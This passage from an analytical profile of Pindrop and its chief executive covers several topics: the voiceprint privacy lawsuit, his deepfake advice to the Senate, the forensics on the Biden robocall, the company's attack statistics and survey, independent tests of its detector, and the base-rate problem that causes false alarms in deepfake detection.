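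With cash coming in, Balasubramaniyan wanted to buy companies that secure video or verify the identity of AI agents, each with $10 million to $30 million in annual recurring revenue. Pindrop had made its first acquisition in March 2021, when it agreed to buy Next Caller, which verifies calls to contact centres. (ION Analytics dates the purchase to 2022.) Pindrop paid in cash and shares and promised more if Next Caller met financial targets. Balasubramaniyan expected the deal to raise revenue by 10% and said that Pindrop might be ready to go public in about 18 months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen-Backed Startup Pindrop Agrees to Buy Next Caller* (2021).

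That would have meant a listing in the autumn of 2022, which did not happen. In 2026 he thought that Pindrop first needed $400 million in ARR, which would take "another four to five years". Reaching that level would require annual growth of 22% to 28% if ARR was $150 million at the time of the interview, or 32% to 41% if it was $100 million. He said that Pindrop's growth rate was rising by 5 to 10 percentage points each year but did not give the rate itself, so it is hard to judge whether the new timetable is more realistic than the old one.

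He still prefers a listing as the outcome for the company's investors, and he is one of them. "I own as much as anyone else," he told Mergermarket, without giving a percentage.

### The Illinois lawsuit over voiceprints

Pindrop's use of voice biometrics led to a lawsuit that lasted nearly seven years. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to give notice and get written permission before they collect biometric data such as voiceprints, the measurements that identify a speaker. In 2019, Illinois residents who had phoned John Hancock, a financial company, about their retirement accounts sued Pindrop and Amazon Web Services. They claimed that Pindrop's software had created voiceprints from the calls and used them to confirm their identities without permission (Mehta, *Is Your Voiceprint Protected?*).

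In *McGoveran v. Amazon Web Services, Inc*, a later ruling on Amazon's part in the case, Judge Stephanos Bibas (2024) described how the calls worked. John Hancock ran its contact centre on Amazon's software and had chosen Pindrop to authenticate some callers. A call from Illinois went to Amazon's servers in Virginia. Pindrop, based in Georgia, then listened in and produced a risk score between 1 and 100, which John Hancock's staff could see. The score contained no voiceprint or recording, but Bibas notes that Pindrop did use the voices of Illinois callers to authenticate them for a time.

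A federal court in Illinois dismissed the original suit for lack of jurisdiction over the companies, and the callers sued again in Delaware. There, Pindrop argued that it was exempt from the Illinois law as a financial institution. The law takes its definition of that term from a federal act that also covers activities closely related to banking, which under Federal Reserve rules include checking identities for financial transactions. Bibas accepted the argument in 2023, as Biometric Update's *Pindrop exempted from biometric data privacy lawsuit* reports. He refused Amazon the same exemption because merely supplying a financial institution was not enough. Amazon won the following year because the relevant conduct had taken place mainly outside Illinois.

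The callers appealed, arguing that Pindrop was only a technology provider. On 12 May 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit unanimously rejected this argument and upheld the dismissal of the claims against both companies, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Third Circuit affirms dismissal of BIPA claims against Amazon and Pindrop* (2026). Because Pindrop was exempt, the court did not have to decide whether the company had obtained proper consent.

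The exemption may help Pindrop less in the future because it depended on John Hancock's customers calling about financial accounts, and Balasubramaniyan is now trying to sell more to retailers and healthcare companies. Pindrop could perhaps use Amazon's argument in those cases, since it did the authentication in Georgia, but the appeals court applied that reasoning only to Amazon. The federal case also didn't settle every dispute over the calls, and in 2025 Bibas declined to block a separate suit against Amazon in an Illinois state court, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon can’t block BIPA voice biometrics case even though federal case failed*.

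### Honours

According to the 2011 radio notice, Balasubramaniyan received a Microsoft scholar award for information assurance, and Pindrop won that year's Business Launch Competition, run by the Georgia Research Alliance and the Technology Association of Georgia. Georgia Tech reports that the RSA Conference, a large security event, later named Pindrop one of its ten most innovative companies. His company biography also lists a place on a Goldman Sachs list of entrepreneurs and "MIT 30 under 30". The second title is doubtful, because the well-known list from *MIT Technology Review* is for innovators under 35. In April 2026, Pindrop (2026) announced that *TIME* had named it one of the year's ten most influential software companies.

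## Becoming a public voice on phone fraud and deepfakes

When Balasubramaniyan first presented PinDr0p in 2010, he wanted to expose false phone numbers. By December 2018, he was also worried about fake voices. In an interview with Fortune, he imagined a hacker who imitates a resident's voice to take over one device in a home, such as a speaker, and then uses that device to control the others.

Pindrop could already show that voices were easy to copy, because the year before it had synthesised the voice of Fortune editor Adam Lashinsky from a YouTube video. Balasubramaniyan had less support for his other claim, that Pindrop could detect any synthesised voice. This would have to include voices from generators nobody had built yet, and the article mentions no test of it. Five years later, he gave a detection rate below 100%.

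### Advice to the Senate

*AI Insight Forum* (2023) is Balasubramaniyan's written statement of 6 December 2023 to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three other senators. He wrote that Pindrop had detected deepfakes with over 99% accuracy, but with 90% accuracy when they came from a generator it had never seen. The error rate was therefore at least ten times as high for unfamiliar generators, and criminals can choose which generator they use. He also cited a Pindrop system's 4.04% error rate in 2019 in ASVspoof, an academic competition in detecting manipulated speech.

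The session was about doomsday scenarios. Balasubramaniyan argued that deepfakes could be the most harmful risk of generative AI because they might "break all online trust". He cited a KPMG figure that deepfake videos online were increasing by 900% a year, and reports that families were losing an average of $11,000 to callers posing as relatives. These are good reasons to take deepfakes seriously, but he did not compare deepfakes with any other AI risk.

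He also responded to predictions that deepfakes would make voice biometrics useless. Biometrics checks whether the right person is speaking, while liveness detection checks whether a human is speaking at all. His example was a fake video of Barack Obama voiced by the comedian Jordan Peele. Liveness detection would catch the artificial face, and biometrics would show that the voice was not Obama's. The example supports using both, but it does not cover the hardest case, a cloned voice that passes the biometric check and that only liveness detection could catch.

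Balasubramaniyan recommended that the National Institute of Standards and Technology create tests and certification for deepfake detectors, which would let buyers check Pindrop's claims as well as its competitors'. He also asked for a pilot programme with industry, labels for AI content on social media, and wider use of watermarks, which are hidden signals that mark a recording's origin. He warned that watermarks would not be enough, because criminals can use open-source generators that add none and a phone line can damage the signal. Finally, he recommended encouraging companies and phone carriers to offer voice biometrics and liveness detection. Pindrop sells both, so it would have benefited directly.

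### The Biden robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, urging them to save their votes for November. The calls also showed a false number and, according to Engadget's *FCC fines political consultant $6 million for deepfake robocalls*, appeared to come from a former chairwoman of the state's Democratic Party.

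News outlets soon recognised the voice as a fake, but NBC News reported that it was nearly impossible to tell which program had produced it. Four days after the call, Balasubramaniyan (2024) named the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs as the program's maker in *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall*.

His account also shows in outline how deepfake voice detection works. Developers train a model on many recordings of real and synthetic speech until it learns patterns that separate them, including some that people cannot hear. Pindrop's researchers took a 39-second recording of the call, filtered out silence and noise, and reduced it to telephone quality. They then split it into 155 segments of a quarter of a second each. (These add up to almost the full 39 seconds, so either the filter removed very little or the segments overlapped.)

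A neural network converted the speech into a "fakeprint", a set of numbers that preserves the traces of machine generation. Pindrop's software also gave each segment a liveness score from 0 (synthetic) to 1 (authentic). The score fell below the threshold of 0.3 after two seconds and stayed there.

To identify the generator, the researchers compared the call with samples from 122 text-to-speech systems. They found a 99% likelihood that the voice came from ElevenLabs "or a TTS system using similar components". *AI-generated audio deepfakes are increasing* (Tuquero, 2024) repeats the percentage without that qualification.

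Balasubramaniyan wrote that ElevenLabs' own classifier supported the result, with a probability of 84%. He did not mention how much this figure depended on the copy of the recording. Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024), in *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs*, ran the recording from the state attorney general through the same classifier and got 2%. They got 84% only with a version that Pindrop had cleaned. Balasubramaniyan told them that a recording of a phone call is harder to analyse because it has lost some of the original file's information. His explanation is plausible, but a classifier whose result changes so much with the preparation of the file provides only weak confirmation.

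Siwei Lyu, a deepfake researcher at the University at Buffalo, also concluded that ElevenLabs' software was the likely source, but he used the same classifier. Much better evidence that Pindrop had named the right company came about four weeks after its announcement. Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician, told NBC News that he had made the recording with ElevenLabs and showed how he had done it. It had taken him about 20 minutes and cost $1.

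Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, confirmed to the Associated Press that he had paid Carpenter $150 and said he had wanted to warn people about AI, Fortune (2024) reports. The US communications regulator's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) fined him $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act for spoofing phone numbers, a form of deception older than deepfakes.

The case made Balasubramaniyan a source for election reporters. In *Biden robocall*, an AFP story carried by eNCA, he called the robocall "the tip of the iceberg" and predicted many more deepfakes before the election. In October, he spoke to S&P Global (2024) about using Pindrop's technology to help journalists and voters.

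Identifying the generator also led to business. Pindrop began working with YouMail, a company that detects robocalls, the next day and announced a partnership seven months later. But by naming ElevenLabs, Pindrop embarrassed a company also backed by Andreessen Horowitz, one of Pindrop's own main investors.

### From one attack a month to one a day

In July 2024, Balasubramaniyan told SecurityWeek that Pindrop had seen around one deepfake attack a month in 2023. Over the previous four months, it had seen at least one a day for every customer, and four a day for some. He attributed the increase to faster tools. When Pindrop began working on detection, the only tool took 20 hours to generate a fake voice, while many now needed three to five seconds.

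A company like Pindrop is well placed to notice such a change because it monitors calls at many large organisations, including attacks that they would never make public. If it used the same detector on the same customers throughout, a steep rise in detections would be good evidence that attacks on those customers had increased.

Balasubramaniyan did not say whether it had. The first figure may mean one attack a month at each customer, in which case attacks rose about thirtyfold. It may also mean one a month across all customers, in which case they rose by a factor of about thirty times the number of customers. An improved detector or a wider rollout of the software would also find attacks that had previously been missed.

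Some detections may also be false alarms. A detector that wrongly flags one genuine call in a thousand would produce 10 false alarms a day at a contact centre that receives 10,000 genuine calls a day. The claim of one attack a day means little unless somebody checked the calls, and the interview does not cover how Pindrop did that. Pindrop's customers also cannot represent everyone who uses a phone, because fraudsters have more reason to attack banks than most other organisations.

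Pindrop made a similar claim in September 2026, when it said that AI-driven attacks had increased by 1,680% between the last quarter of 2024 and June 2026. That is nearly eighteen times as many. Without the starting number, readers can't tell whether attacks rose from 10 to 178 or from 10,000 to 178,000.

### AI agents and fake job applicants

As Pindrop moved into video, Balasubramaniyan still argued that sound mattered more. In April 2025, he told Biometric Update that even in a video deepfake, the request to transfer $25 million is made by voice. This is a fair description of payment fraud, though it also suits Pindrop's business, which specialises in voices. It applies less well to fake job interviews, where the applicant's face is part of the deception.

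By 2026 he was also talking about job interviews. ION Analytics reported that during the RSAC security conference in San Francisco, he said one in six job candidates is fake. He also said that one in 47 applicants for US jobs, mostly in IT, came from North Korea in the first three months of the year, compared with one in 343 in 2025. North Korean workers do pose as Americans to get remote IT jobs, but Balasubramaniyan gave no source for these rates. They are more believable for remote IT jobs at companies that use Pindrop than for the whole US job market. "Fake" could also mean anything from an AI-generated face to a real person using another name.

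Balasubramaniyan said bots made up 4% of cyberattacks in financial services, 30% in retail and 70% in healthcare. These are shares of each industry's own total, so they do not show that healthcare receives the most bot attacks.

If a customer asks an AI agent to phone the bank, the voice will be synthetic but the call may be legitimate, so liveness detection is not enough and the bank needs to know whom the agent represents. Balasubramaniyan said competitors such as Reality Defender deal only with deepfakes, while Pindrop solves "the entire identity problem in an agentic world". His plan to buy companies in that field suggests Pindrop's solution was not yet complete.

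### The September 2026 survey

Pindrop published its Deepfake Readiness Index on 28 September 2026. It surveyed 250 US security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, according to the press release in IT Business Net's *Deepfakes Are Hitting the Enterprise, but 90% Lack Purpose-Built Defenses* (2026). The main results were:

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Concerned that their organisation is unprepared for a deepfake attack | 93% |
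| Encountered or suspected an attack in the past year | 74% |
| Expect defences to improve faster than attacks | 74% |
| Believe one attack could put a company like theirs out of business | 37% |
| Report having purpose-built tools | 10% |

About a quarter of the organisations that had experienced or suspected an attack, only about 46 respondents, put the cost of a single incident at $1 million or more. The release omits how Pindrop chose the participants. If they were a random sample, the margin of error for the 74% who encountered or suspected an attack would be about five percentage points, but leaders who already worry about deepfakes may have been more willing to take part.

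Pindrop sells purpose-built deepfake detection, so the survey measures a need for its own product. The wording helps make that need look large, because "encountered or suspect" includes attacks that may never have happened. A company without a deepfake detector also has a useful defence if it requires staff to call back before any transfer.

Surveys by other organisations found fewer attacks but similar worries. In Gartner's *Why CIOs Can’t Ignore the Rising Tide of Deepfake Attacks* (2025), 43% of 302 cybersecurity leaders reported at least one incident in an audio call and 37% in a video call. *Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls* (Kobie, 2026) reports a newer Gartner figure of 41% for deepfake attacks in the past year. These figures do not show a steep rise in the share of affected companies, though the questions may have differed. They could still be consistent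 with Pindrop's 1,680% if the same companies received many more attacks. According to SAS's *Study*, 7% of anti-fraud professionals surveyed by the software company and the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners considered their organisations more than moderately prepared for AI-fuelled fraud. SAS sells data and AI software, so it also has a commercial interest.

### Outside tests of Pindrop's detector

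In April 2024, Pindrop received a recognition award for large organisations, which carried no money, in a voice-cloning challenge run by the FTC, the US consumer protection agency. Elie Khoury was listed first among the four team members, and Balasubramaniyan was not listed. Pindrop said the award "recognizes and validates" its decade of work, but according to MPR News' *The government announced winners of a contest* (2024), the judges did not test the entries under real-world conditions.

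NPR tested Pindrop and two other detectors that month. Reporters submitted 84 short clips, about half real recordings of three NPR journalists and the rest clones of their voices. Pindrop got all but three right, according to Michigan Public's *Using AI to detect AI-generated deepfakes can work for audio* (2024). AI or Not got about half wrong, and AI Voice Detector misjudged 20. Pindrop was clearly the most accurate of the three, but with so few clips, its true error rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 1% to 10%. All the clones came from one generator, and NPR called the experiment anecdotal.

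Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, a larger test, ranks systems on 4,524 English clips, half real and half synthetic. Pindrop's accuracy was 95.05%. It wrongly flagged 6.2% of the real clips and missed 3.7% of the fakes, 224 errors in all. An early release placed Pindrop fourth. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) reports that by 29 October 2026 Pindrop was 13th of 28 with the same score, because better systems had joined. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh work for Neural Defend, the competitor in first place, whose two models made three errors each.

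Podonos keeps the correct answers secret, but Pindrop ran the detector itself and sent in the results, and nobody outside Pindrop could check that it had used the version it sells. The clips are also studio recordings averaging 4.8 seconds, while Pindrop was built for phone calls that last minutes. Podonos has prepared versions of the clips with telephone codecs, including G.711 and G.729, but had published no results for them by the end of October.

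A longer phone call gives a deepfake detector more speech to judge, but compression and noise can hide the signs of synthetic speech. *AUDDT* (2025) warns that detectors often do much worse outside the laboratory, partly because real recordings pass through several kinds of processing. For instance, software that removes background noise from an online meeting also changes a genuine voice.

### Why rare fakes cause many false alarms

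Balasubramaniyan told SecurityWeek that he could catch 99% of deepfake voices. A high catch rate alone is weak evidence that a detector is useful, since one open-source system on the Podonos leaderboard caught every fake by labelling every clip as fake.

Suppose a bank receives a million calls, of which 1,000 are fake. A detector that catches 99% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine calls will raise 990 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones. Only about one alarm in eleven will be real. In general,

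share of alarms that are real = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f),

where p is the share of calls that are fake, d is the share of fakes that the detector catches and f is the share of genuine calls that it wrongly flags.

| Detector | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 990 | 9,990 | 9.0% |
| Pindrop's error rates on the Podonos clips | 963 | 61,938 | 1.5% |
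| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 990 | 999 | 49.8% |

The middle row shows that wrongly flagging fewer genuine calls helps much more than catching the last few fakes. It is not a forecast for a real bank, which could set a stricter threshold for flagging calls and accept missing more fakes.

In his Senate statement, Balasubramaniyan recommends combining liveness detection with other evidence, such as the caller's device, the route of the call and the caller's behaviour. This is a good way to reduce false alarms. Suppose a second check flags 90% of the fakes and 1% of the genuine calls. If its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first detector, the calls flagged by both will include 891 fakes and about 100 genuine calls. In practice the mistakes may be related, since a poor connection could make both an honest customer's voice and the call's route seem suspicious.

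### Will detection keep working?

Visar Berisha, a professor at Arizona State University and another winner of the FTC challenge, expects AI-based detectors to work worse over time until they "stop working altogether". He compares them with detectors of AI-written text, which OpenAI abandoned after poor results. His winning entry, OriginStory, uses sensors to confirm that a human is speaking at the moment of recording, so he has an alternative to promote. His method cannot help a bank whose callers' phones lack the right sensors.

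Balasubramaniyan told SecurityWeek that detection was ahead of the attackers and would stay there with continued research. He thinks an imperfect detector is good enough if it makes fraud so difficult or expensive that attackers go elsewhere. That may be enough for a bank that buys the software, but the attackers could turn to organisations that have not bought it, or to people at home. He described weekends when callers using the cloned voices of relatives targeted all the older residents of a county.
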